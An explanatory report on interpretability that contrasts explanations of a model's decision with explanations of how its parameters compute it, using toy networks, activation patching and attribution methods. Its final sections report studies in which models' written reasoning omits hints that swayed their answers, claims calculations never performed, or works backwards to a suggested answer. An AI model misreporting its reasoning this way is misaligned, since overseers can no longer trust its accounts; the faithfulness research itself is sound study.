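# Explaining what a model decided and explaining how its parameters compute the decision

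## Parameters, activations and the two questions asked of a network

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a sentence or a sound recording, into an output, such as the next word or a label. Its designers choose a general form, the architecture, which contains a great many adjustable numbers. A training procedure then adjusts those numbers until the outputs on a large body of examples are good enough. The resulting network often works well, but the people who trained it usually cannot say how. Interpretability is the research field that tries to find out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers in this field know every number in the network exactly and can repeat any experiment perfectly, yet still do not understand the system.

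### Parameters and activations

A network is usually written as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ (theta) stands for the parameters, also called weights, which are all the numbers that training sets. One can picture θ as one long list or as a collection of matrices (tables of numbers), one for each step at which the network multiplies by a matrix. The small language model that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* has 67 million parameters, and the largest models have trillions. After training, θ stays the same for every input.

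Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes on the way from x to the output, and they vary with x. Suppose a unit has two inputs, the weights 2 and −1, and a rule that turns any negative result into zero. On the input (3, 1), the unit yields 2·3 − 1·1 = 5. On (1, 4), it yields 2·1 − 1·4 = −2, which the rule turns into 0. The weights 2 and −1 are parameters, which stay the same for both inputs, and the results 5 and 0 are activations. The rule is a nonlinearity, a fixed function set by the architecture. Without nonlinearities, a series of matrix multiplications would be equivalent to a single one.

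The second input also shows how a network can leave some of its parameters unused on a given input. When a unit outputs zero, the weights leading out of it make no difference on that input. Bushnaq and colleagues start from the observation that this seems to happen on a large scale, with the network using different parts of θ for different inputs.

Today's language models use an architecture called the transformer. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains for readers outside the field that the model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("Colosseum" takes four tokens in one version of Llama). Each token becomes a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises step by step. An activation in this setting is the list at one layer and one token position. Each run of the model produces one new token, using only the weights and the text in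 the prompt.

In his 2022 essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah compares a neural network to a computer. The parameters correspond to a compiled program, the activations to the contents of memory while the program runs, and the architecture to the processor. Each parameter describes how earlier activations affect later ones. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) similarly says that activations represent information, while weights read it, transform it and write the result into later activations.

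Parameters and activations belong to one subject, though. A line of code such as y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who does not know what x and y stand for. Similarly, Olah concludes that one can understand a network's parameter only by understanding the activations it connects. Cao and colleagues complain that most methods nevertheless study one or the other.

### Decisions, algorithms and interventions

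In this report, "decision" means the output a network gives on one input, such as the label "rain" for a particular recording, and does not imply deliberation.

An algorithm is a sequence of steps that computes a function, and many algorithms can compute the same function. For example, one person can add the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, while another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result, and both get 5,050. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place algorithms using three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished in 1982. The top level is what a system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The middle level is the steps and representations the system uses to compute it, and the bottom level is the physical realisation. For a neural network, the bottom level consists of matrix multiplications on computer chips. Researchers already know essentially everything about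 that level, and what they still don't know is mostly at the middle level.

Outputs alone do not reveal the middle level, because different algorithms can give the same answer on every input anyone has checked. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, call this a common motivation for looking inside networks, but they warn against concluding that behaviour is uninformative. Two algorithms that give the same answers in ordinary cases may fail in different unusual ones, so carefully recording where a network fails provides evidence about the steps it follows.

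The other way to get evidence is to intervene, which means changing one part of a system to see what else changes. Lincroft and colleagues separate techniques for only observing a network's internal state from techniques for altering it. Observation shows what information is present, but later steps in the network may not use all of it. Altering the state shows which information the network uses.

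In ablation, the simplest intervention, the researcher removes a part of the network or replaces its activation with something neutral. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026), a review of the field, lists three common replacements: zero, the part's average value over a dataset, and its value on some other input. Using the value from another input is also called activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives several other names for this, including interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation, and the literature switches freely between them.

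An activation-patching experiment needs three runs. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model first processes a sentence about the Eiffel Tower's location that stops before naming the city, and completes it with "Paris". In the second run, it completes a similar sentence about the Colosseum with "Rome". In the third run, the model processes the Colosseum sentence again, but the researcher replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one stored from the first run. The stored activation came from layer 20, at the word "Tower", and the model then placed the Colosseum in Paris. That activation was therefore sufficient, in that context, to produce the other answer. If the answer had stayed "Rome", the information that distinguishes the two sentences would have been somewhere else. A single patch proves little about the model in general, so researchers normally repeat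 the experiment over many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

The same procedure works on networks that don't process text. Cirillo and colleagues ran a sound-classifying network on a recording of a vacuum cleaner and on one of rain. They then reran it on the rain while overwriting the activation of one module near the start of the network with its vacuum-cleaner value. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network changed its answer. Patching the corresponding module in the second or third block also flipped the label, but patching later blocks did not. The experiment therefore shows a place through which the decisive information passes, but not how the weights in those early modules process a sound to tell a vacuum cleaner from rain.

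### Why this decision, and how this class of problems

Lee Sharkey, who also co-wrote *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, published a survey of the field's open problems with a large group of colleagues in January 2025. They distinguish research that addresses "Why did my model make this particular decision?" from research that addresses "How did my model solve this general class of problems?"

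Methods for answering the "why" question mostly attribute a decision to features of the input. Cirillo and colleagues name integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, name LIME and SHAP. Methods for answering the "how" question try to reverse-engineer the network, and currently include probes, sparse autoencoders, activation patching and circuit discovery.

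One of Sharkey and colleagues' two questions is a "why" question about a single case, and the other is a "how" question about a whole class of cases. Combining each type of question with each scope gives four questions, shown here for the sound classifier.

| | One recording | Any recording |
|---|---|---|
| Why | What in this recording led to the label "rain"? | What does the network generally rely on when it labels sounds? |
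| How | By what steps did the network get from this recording to "rain"? | What procedure do the parameters carry out on recordings? |

The survey's pair sits in the top left and bottom right corners, but the other two corners also have examples. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka assign "why?" to explainability and "how?" to interpretability. They treat the contrast between explaining one prediction and explaining a model's overall behaviour as a separate distinction that applies to explanation methods generally. In the bottom left corner, Bushnaq and colleagues trace how pieces of a model's parameters contribute to its choice of "her" over "his" in a single sentence about a princess and her crown.

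This matters when comparing the two lines of work. Suppose an account of how a network recognises curves in all photographs is more useful for predicting new cases than a heat map for one photograph. The account might be more useful because it describes steps, or only because it covers more photographs. A fair test would have to hold one of these factors constant.

The two differences tend to go together in practice because a network has too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it by going through them one by one. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of values in each input. Olah describes saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect the output, as one response to this problem, because they cover only the neighbourhood of a single input. Reverse engineers of software instead study a program's code, which is a finite description of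 what the program does on every input. A network's parameters are a finite description in the same sense, so someone who could read them would understand the network's behaviour across all inputs, but reading them is difficult.

The words "why" and "how" don't reliably distinguish the two kinds of explanation. Williams and colleagues open their paper by asking both questions together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that every scientific explanation answers a "why" question, and they include among the questions for mechanistic research why a network generalises in the specific way it does, which most people would call a "how" question. Naming the explanations by their content is safer. A what-explanation describes what the model decided on an input and on what grounds. A how-explanation gives the steps by which the parameters turn a whole class of inputs into outputs.

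### The word "mechanistic"

Research on the "how" question is usually called mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the term to Olah, who first used it publicly in 2020 in a series of articles by researchers at OpenAI. Interpretability at that time mostly meant saliency maps for image classifiers, and there was growing evidence that many of these maps were untrustworthy. Olah has said he wanted a name that would distinguish his group's work from saliency maps.

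The group's founding article, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), argued that a network's activations contain understandable features, that weights connect these features into circuits, and that a patient researcher can read meaningful algorithms off those weights. Its best example was a family of units in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curved edges, each at its own angle. The weights running into such a unit from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer are large and positive along the shape of the curve. The researchers then set weights by hand based on this understanding, and the artificial detectors behaved much like the original ones. They acknowledged that they did not know the role of many smaller weights and had not explained units that responded to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. A later article in the series,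 *Visualizing Weights* (2021), compared weights to a program's compiled instructions and called them the fundamental thing to understand.

"Mechanistic" had a fairly definite sense in this setting. A causal mechanism is a function that turns some variables, the causes, into others, the effects, and a mechanistic explanation shows how such parts together produce the behaviour in question. Usage has since spread out a good deal. Saphra and Wiegreffe count four meanings:

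- research that finds the causal mechanisms linking input to output by way of a network's internal representations;
- any research that describes a network's internals, causal or not;
- whatever comes out of one particular community, which formed around Olah's work and concerns about AI safety;
- all interpretability research on AI, and on language models especially.

Some authors are stricter than even the narrowest of these definitions and require a complete causal path from input to output. That would exclude most of the early work, including the well-known discovery of "induction heads", parts of a transformer that help it continue a repeated pattern such as ABABA with B. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are also strict, reserving the term for causal explanations that an experiment could refute. Cirillo and colleagues (2026) are broader in practice. They introduce the field as a search for causally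 responsible components, but their categories also include methods that only display activations and change nothing.

A paper's label is therefore a poor guide to which kind of explanation the paper contains, and may not even mean that anyone looked at the weights. Most of the field's effort has gone into activations, as Goodfire, an interpretability company, observes in its *Paper Summary* of work by Bushnaq and colleagues, several of whom work there. Methods that split the parameters into parts have only recently been applied to a complete language model, and that model was small.

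Three questions remain. The first is what a how-explanation contains that a what-explanation lacks when both cover the same range of inputs. The second is whether the claim that how-explanations are more causal is right, given that activation patching is a causal experiment but yields no algorithm. The third is what evidence would distinguish the two, given that both may predict the same outputs on every input a researcher has tried.

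## What each kind of explanation says

Suppose a researcher finds that a language model has a "Paris feature", a pattern of activations that appears when the text is about Paris. This finding doesn't explain how the model builds the feature out of simpler ones or what it then computes with it. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, an introduction to one method of splitting parameters into parts, uses this example to contrast the "what" with the "how". Deciding which kind a given explanation belongs to is harder than understanding the contrast in this example, and it helps to ask what would make the explanation false.

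### What would make each kind false

A what-explanation names a decision and its grounds, such as "The network returned 7 because 7 is the larger of the two numbers." This explanation is false if the network returned another number or returned 7 for a different reason. The basic way to test the stated grounds is to change the input. On (7, 5), a network that returns the larger number and one that always repeats its first input both return 7. On (3, 5), the network that returns the larger number gives 5, and the one that repeats its first input gives 3.

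An explanation of what a model decided stays true if someone replaces the model with another that makes the same decision on the same grounds. If the replacement gives the same answer on different grounds, the explanation may no longer be true, as the example of the repeating network shows.

A how-explanation covers a whole class of inputs, so it is false if its steps fit only some of them. It is also false if the network takes steps other than the stated ones, even if the explanation predicts every output correctly. A how-explanation can therefore be true of one network and false of another that makes the same decisions on the same grounds, and nobody who saw only the inputs and outputs would notice the difference.

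With a correct how-explanation, one can calculate the output for any input in the class, and so work out what the output depends on. A how-explanation therefore usually contains most of the what-explanation, but parameters don't record what the numbers stand for. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, gives the example of a system that rates loan applicants. A bank employee who sees the output 0.794 has to know that it means a fairly high financial risk, and that knowledge comes from the setting in which the bank uses the system.

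### Four networks that return the larger of two numbers

The difference is easiest to see in networks small enough to write out. Each of the four below takes two numbers, a and b, and returns the larger one. The rule in the earlier example that turns negative numbers into zero is usually called ReLU. Ablating a unit here means setting its ReLU output to zero. Network C has two ReLU units, and its entries are for the first.

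| Network | Formula | Output on (7, 5) | Unit ablated, (7, 5) | Unit ablated, (5, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | a + ReLU(b − a) | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| B | b + ReLU(a − b) | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| C | ½(a + b) + ½ReLU(a − b) + ½ReLU(b − a) | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| D | b + ½ReLU(2(a − b)) | 7 | 5 | 7 |

On (7, 5), A starts from 7, computes 5 − 7 = −2, turns this into 0 and returns 7. B starts from 5, computes 7 − 5 = 2 and adds it. C starts from the average, 6, and adds half the gap between the numbers, which is 1. D starts from 5 like B, but doubles the difference to 4 and halves it back to 2 before adding it.

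The what-explanation "7, because 7 is larger" is true of all four networks, which agree on every pair of numbers as long as nobody interferes with them. A how-explanation of B is that it subtracts b from a, replaces a negative result with zero, and adds what is left to b. If that is right, ablating the unit in B on the pair (7, 5) should remove the added amount and leave 5, and it does. The same explanation is false of A, where the ablation gives 7, and of C, where it gives 6.

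Testing A on a single input can also mislead. Ablating its unit doesn't change the answer on (7, 5), so a researcher who tried only this pair might conclude that the unit never affects the answer. On (5, 7), the same ablation lowers the answer from 7 to 5.

B and D have different parameters but take the same steps. The weights into and out of the unit are 1, −1 and 1 in B, and 2, −2 and ½ in D. For any positive number k, ReLU(kx) equals k·ReLU(x), so multiplying the unit's input by k and dividing its output by k doesn't change the result. D is the case k = 2, and other positive values of k give more networks with the same steps. If the unit's output is set to 1 on the input (7, 5), B returns 6 and D returns 5.5. This is only a difference of scale, because setting the unit's output to 2 in D also gives 6.

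A what-explanation can also include grounds inside the network. On (7, 5), the unit in B holds 2, the amount by which a exceeds b, and it is correct to say that B's answer depends on this internal record of the excess. This is still a what-explanation, because it names what the unit holds without giving the steps that produce or use it. But it is false of A, whose unit holds 0 on this input. The more of a network's internal contents a what-explanation includes, the fewer other networks it is true of.

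### Whether A and B run the same algorithm

It is less clear whether A and B use the same method. Each starts from one of the two numbers and adds any amount by which the other exceeds it, and swapping the inputs turns one network into the other. A teacher explaining how to find the larger number would count them as one method, but a researcher predicting the effect of an ablation on (7, 5) must distinguish them.

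Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no definition will settle such cases for every purpose. For example, Euclid found the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated subtraction, while modern textbooks usually divide. Mathematicians call both versions Euclid's algorithm, even though subtraction takes more steps and a child who has not yet learned division can do it. In another of their examples, which is closer to A and B, one program sorts numbers upwards and another sorts them downwards, and one can regard them as a single algorithm applied to two orderings. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* also treats the choice of when two programs share an algorithm as subjective. The options range from counting every program as its own algorithm to counting all programs that perform the same operation as one.

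Blass and his co-authors also describe long chains of programs in which each program is only trivially different from the next, although the two ends look like different algorithms. A, B and C lie on a chain of this kind. For any t between 0 and 1, the formula

(1 − t)·a + t·b + t·ReLU(a − b) + (1 − t)·ReLU(b − a)

gives the larger of the two numbers. It is A when t is 0, C when t is ½ and B when t is 1. With both units ablated, the output on (7, 5) is 7 − 2t, which falls smoothly from 7 through 6 to 5. There is no point at which one algorithm obviously stops and another starts.

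A later paper with the same title, *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), replaces the yes-or-no question with a distance between programs, based on chains of changes that don't alter what a program computes. It does this because the obvious yes-or-no criteria fail. If all programs with the same outputs count as the same algorithm, then a fast method for a network-design problem is the same as one that tries every possibility. Requiring identical code would make two programs different algorithms even if they differed only by a comment. A distance seems better suited to neural networks, since their parameters vary continuously.

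A workable convention is that two networks share a how-explanation if their parts can be paired up so that the same steps, apart from changes of scale, predict the results of the same interventions in both. By this convention, B and D share a how-explanation, but A and B do not unless one also exchanges their inputs. The convention assumes that the purpose is to predict what happens when somebody changes the network, and people with other purposes may reasonably count how-explanations differently.

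### Where the two kinds fall among Marr's levels

Marr's three levels apply directly to the four networks. The top, or computational, level covers the task of returning the larger number and the reason for doing so. For example, a and b might be readings from two smoke detectors, and an alarm should follow the higher one. The middle, or algorithmic, level covers the procedure, such as starting from b and adding the excess. The bottom, or implementational, level covers whatever physically carries out the procedure.

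Zednik assigns four questions to the levels, with "what" and "why" at the top, "how" in the middle and "where" at the bottom. "What" means the function from inputs to outputs, and "why" means how that function corresponds to something in the environment. An explanation of what a model decided usually covers some of both.

Marr's middle level covers both representations and algorithms. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) divides research on the insides of networks the same way. It uses "semantic interpretation" for the study of which representations a model has learned and uses, and "algorithmic interpretation" for the study of which operations the model performs on them. The finding that a unit in B holds the excess of a over b is semantic, and the sequence of subtracting, replacing negatives and adding is algorithmic. The distinction between what and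 how therefore falls within Marr's middle level rather than between two of his levels.

Researchers disagree about which level of analysis the parameters belong to. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) places the study of artificial neurons, circuits and activation patching at the implementational level. Davies and Khakzar place the study of circuits at the algorithmic level, and others reserve the implementational level for computer chips. Ku and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks blur the line between these two levels, so an explanation may have components from both.

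The small networks show this blurring. Changing B's weights can turn it into D, which keeps the same steps, or into A, which has different steps, at least for anyone interested in ablations. The list of numbers doesn't show which changes matter to the algorithm. An engineer can move an ordinary computer program to a different processor and point to the program and the processor separately, but in a network the same numbers specify the procedure and help carry it out. A how-explanation therefore has to include both the steps and how the parameters carry out each one.

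However, a printout of the parameters is not a how-explanation. Zednik points out that individual parameter values rarely answer a "how" question usefully, because often nobody can tell in advance whether changing one will transform the system's behaviour or have no visible effect. The formula for B is easy to read as a procedure because it has so few numbers. Even there, the useful description, "start from b and add the excess", leaves out the doubling and halving that distinguish D.

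### Distinctions that are easy to confuse with this one

**One case or general.** The explanations of B that have come up so far fill all four combinations:

| | On (7, 5) | On any pair |
|---|---|---|
| What | B returned 7 because 7 is the larger number. | B returns the larger number, whichever position it is in. |
| How | B computed 7 − 5 = 2 and added it to 5. | B subtracts b from a, replaces a negative result with zero and adds what is left to b. |

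Only the bottom right cell is a how-explanation in the full sense. The bottom left cell is a trace, a record of the steps on one input, and different procedures can produce the same trace. For example, a faulty network that always adds the gap between the two numbers to b also computes 7 − 5 = 2 and 5 + 2 = 7 on (7, 5), but on (5, 7) it returns 9 instead of 7.

Published definitions often combine an explanation's scope with its content. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts explaining a model's "functionality", the general logic by which it turns inputs into outputs, with explaining its "behaviour", how or why it produced a particular output. But some what-explanations are both general and informative. Ku and colleagues describe researchers who reasoned that, because language models learn to predict text, the models should do better when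 the correct answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where this ought not to matter. The researchers then asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, a number that people write less often. This explanation identifies something that affects the model's answers across many inputs, without describing any steps in the computation.

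**Correlational or causal.** *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists the distinction between correlational and causal among the established ways of sorting interpretability research. This distinction concerns whether the evidence for an explanation comes from observing a network or intervening on it, whereas the distinction between what and how concerns the explanation's content. Changing 7 to 4 in the input is an intervention, and it supports a what-explanation. Observation alone can favour one set of steps over another. Zednik describes an experiment by Hupkes and others on a network that reads sums such as (5−((2−3)+7)) one symbol at a time. After reading the 3, a network that works out the inner brackets first should hold −1, while one that keeps a running total, reversing signs where necessary, should hold 6. The researchers trained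 small extra networks to read such values from the activations, and the readings fitted the running total better. This is evidence about the procedure, though weaker than an intervention would provide.

**Concept-based or reverse engineering.** Sharkey and colleagues divide the field by where a researcher starts. In concept-based work, the researcher picks a human concept and looks for parts of the network that correspond to it. In reverse engineering, the researcher takes the network apart first and then tries to find out what each part does. One researcher might look for "the excess of a over b" and find the unit in B, while another might start with the unit and discover that it holds this excess, and both would have the same what-explanation of it. Reverse engineering aims at a how-explanation, but a researcher can break a network into thousands of parts, label each with the inputs that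 activate it, and still not know how the parts work together.

**Interpretation or explanation.** *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US standards agency NIST, proposes another pair of terms. An interpretation gives the meaning of an output in relation to the system's purpose and the user's goals. An explanation describes the mechanism or implementation that led to the output. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic, and the explanation is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow.

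This distinction divides cases differently from the one between what and how, though the two look similar. The software turned on the light because fuel was flowing irregularly. Broniatowski counts that reason as explanation, but it belongs in a what-explanation. The same is true of the reason in another of the report's examples, where a classifier labels a job candidate "not eligible" because the candidate's qualifications are inferior to those of certain reference candidates. Broniatowski then mentions a more detailed explanation, which would use the classifier's numerical parameters to show how it combined the candidate's attributes. That is closer to a how-explanation. Advice to see a mechanic is neither kind, since it concerns what the user should do next.

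### Linear models, lookup tables and attribution graphs

In a linear model, the two kinds of explanation are nearly the same. Suppose a lender computes a score as 3 × income − 2 × debt. An applicant with income 4 and debt 5 scores 12 − 10 = 2. The explanation of what the model decided is that income added 12 and debt subtracted 10, and the explanation of how it computed the score is that it multiplied income by 3 and debt by −2, then added the results. Both explanations use the weights 3 and −2. Mittelstadt therefore counts the weights of a linear model among the parts of a model that people can understand.

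The two kinds of explanation merge in the first model because it has only one step, but they can differ in a linear model with an intermediate step. For example, a second linear model could first compute income minus debt, which is −1, then double this and add income, again giving 2. It weighs income and debt exactly as the first model does for every applicant. But ablating its intermediate result changes the score to 4, and the first model has no such result to ablate.

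A lookup table is a harder case. Imagine a network that stores the answer for each of the 100 pairs of digits from 0 to 9. The explanation "7, because 7 is larger" passes the input test, since changing the digits always yields the larger one, although no part of the network compares sizes. The how-explanation is that the network finds the entry for the pair and returns it. This is true of every pair, but it explains almost nothing because all the information is in the entries. Changing the entry for (7, 5) would alter only that answer. B uses the same subtraction for every pair, and a how-explanation is interesting largely because it describes such shared steps. Sharkey and colleagues describe it as a basic hypothesis of deep learning that networks generalise because they share computation between inputs in this way.

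There is no sharp boundary between a table and a more interesting algorithm. Blass and colleagues compare two programs that work with 63 yes-or-no values arranged as a branching tree. One checks six values in turn, using each answer to choose which to check next. The other reads all 63 at once and looks up the combination in an enormous table. A series of intermediate programs connects them. Each reads one more value in advance than the program before it and differs from it only by a little bookkeeping.

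Lookup tables also show that an explanation can consist entirely of parameters and still not explain how a network computes its answers. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine splitting a network's parameters by inventing a separate piece for each training example, chosen to reproduce the network's output on that example alone. The pieces would match the network on all its training data, but someone could construct them without looking inside it. They would reveal nothing about the network's computation and would not extend to new examples.

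Attribution graphs fall between the two kinds. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how to draw one. A researcher runs the model on one prompt and freezes every nonlinear step in the state it had on that prompt. The model then behaves like a linear one near that prompt. The strength of each arrow is the activation at its start multiplied by the weight that connects it to the part at its end in the frozen model.

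For B on (7, 5), the arrows into the unit have strengths 7 and −5. An arrow of strength 2 goes from the unit to the output, and another of strength 5 goes there directly from b. For A on (7, 5), the only arrow with nonzero strength goes directly from a to the output. The graphs therefore distinguish two networks that share the what-explanation "7, because 7 is larger". But on (5, 7) the unit in B is inactive and B's graph looks quite different, and neither of B's graphs contains the rule that determines when the unit is active. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own graphs: nobody could compute the model's output from them without going back to the model. Applying the version of B frozen at (7, 5) to (3, 8) would give 8 + (3 − 8) = 3, but the network returns 8.

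## Explaining the decision from inputs, self-reports and activations

A researcher needed several hours to understand the attribution graph for a prompt of a few dozen words, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Most explanations of what a model decided come from quicker methods. A researcher can change the input and watch the output, ask the model why it answered as it did, or read its activations.

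### What in the input mattered

Input attribution gives each part of an input a number for how much it contributed to the output. Integrated gradients, one of the standard methods, compares the input x with a neutral baseline x′, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up how sensitive the output is to each value along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

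Here i indexes the input values, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), the total change in the output between the baseline and the real input.

Networks A, B, C and D all return the larger of two numbers, a and b. With the input (7, 5) and the baseline (0, 0), a is the larger number all along the line from the baseline to the input, so the output rises with a and does not depend on b. The attributions are therefore 7 for a and 0 for b. They are the same for all four networks because the formula depends only on the function f, which the networks share, so no choice of input or baseline would distinguish them.

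The choice of baseline changes the attributions, though. Starting from (0, 6), the second number is larger for the first three quarters of the line, and the attributions are 1.75 for a and −0.75 for b. The earlier attributions explain why the network returned 7 rather than 0, and these explain why it returned 7 rather than 6. Someone who sees only a heat map may not know which comparison it is based on.

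*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes LIME and SHAP as fitting a simple model that predicts the complicated one near a given input. Near (7, 5), the best simple model of any of the four networks is "the output equals a". Like the version of B frozen at that input, it fails once b is larger than a. Some attribution methods also fail in a less obvious way, producing much the same heat map after a researcher randomises the network's weights.

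A counterfactual explanation instead names a change to the input that would have led to a different decision. A program finds one by searching for the input closest to x that gets the desired result. Suppose the lender who scores applicants as 3 × income − 2 × debt approves loans at a score of 5 or higher. The applicant with income 4 and debt 5 scored 2. Raising income to 5 or cutting debt to 3.5 would have been enough. If "closest" means straight-line distance, the closest input that gets approved has an income of about 4.7 and a debt of about 4.5.

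All three statements are true, and which one is useful depends on what the applicant can change. But they are also true of the lender's other model, which reaches the same scores through an intermediate step. That difference matters to an engineer who plans to modify the model, but not to an applicant who wants a loan.

### Asking the model how it added two numbers

Language models can also explain their answers in words. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

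Their tracing of the model's internal computation instead showed two paths running in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92, while the other used the last digits to determine that the answer had to end in 5. Together, these results give 95.

The model's account is a how-explanation, and it is wrong about this network. The what-explanation, that the model said 95 because 36 and 59 add up to 95, is still correct. Anthropic suggests that the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic in its activations without any such examples. Nothing in training required the two to agree. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so it may have missed other paths.

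In this case the explanation came after the answer and could not have affected it. A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before answering, can be part of the computation because the model processes its own text as it continues. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64 as part of a problem, the researchers found internal features for the square root of 64, which matched the step it wrote down. When the problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When given a suggested answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead there.

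*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task, but also that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

### Whether stated reasoning mentions a hint

In most experiments on the faithfulness of written reasoning, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model acknowledges this in its reasoning.

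Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran this test on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. They compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which have had extra training to write long chains of thought. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the non-reasoning DeepSeek model.

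Later in 2025, Chen and colleagues used six types of hint and got lower figures, 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also trained models in settings that rewarded following the hints. The models learned to use the hints, but their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the design to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of the six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. In 10,276 runs, the model switched to the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. The share of these runs in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a weak predictor of it.

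These percentages depend heavily on the judging method, and Young used two. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The other accepted any reasoning that contained certain key phrases and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three models. The comparison leaves out the sixth type of hint, which only reorders the options and so adds no text that the reasoning could mention.

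| What the hint claimed | Claude Sonnet 4 | Key phrases, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question list this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

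The professor hint has the second-lowest rate by one method and the highest by the other, probably because the reasoning often mentions the professor without saying that the professor's opinion decided the answer, and a search for key phrases counts that as an acknowledgement. The wording of the hints also matters. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues, which Young attributes partly to more explicit hints. A single faithfulness percentage therefore doesn't mean much without the exact hints and judge used to measure it.

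A user who sees only the final answer gets a much worse explanation of what the model decided than the reasoning trace contains. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the reasoning traces acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Hint experiments test only whether a model's stated reasons omit a factor known to have changed its answer. Reasoning that mentions the hint may still misdescribe everything else. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites Zaman and Srivastava, who argue that a trace omitting the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because the model has a limited reasoning budget.

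*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* proposes a more forgiving standard, under which a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do on related inputs. In its test, an observer tries to predict the model's answer to a slightly changed question, with and without the model's explanation. The paper finds that self-explanations help overall. This is compatible with the hint results, because an explanation can leave out one influence and still convey useful information about others. However, the test assesses only what-explanations. "I carried the 1" would help an observer predict that the model will add 36 and 58 correctly, whether or not it adds by carrying.

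There is no agreed set of faithfulness tests yet. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness results. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish some, but the two companies measure different things.

### Checking stated reasoning against activations

A newer approach compares what the model writes with what researchers can detect inside it. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) did this for three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters. One task was to multiply two-digit numbers by writing out two partial products and adding them. For 23 × 47, the partial products are 161 and 920, which add up to 1,081.

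To test whether a model used its written steps, the researchers slightly changed one partial product and let the model continue. If 161 becomes 165 and the model then writes 1,085, its answer depends on the written steps. If it still writes 1,081, it probably recalled the answer or got it some other way. The researchers used these results to train a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, to distinguish the two cases without changing the text.

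In 23.6% of cases, Qwen3-8B's written steps added up correctly but the probe indicated that the answer did not come from them. Llama 3.1 more often showed the opposite pattern. In 26.2% of cases, its answer depended on the partial products but it wrote down the wrong sum. Hong and colleagues count both as misalignment between the text and the computation. The second type is debatable, because a wrong written sum may accurately record a mistaken addition.

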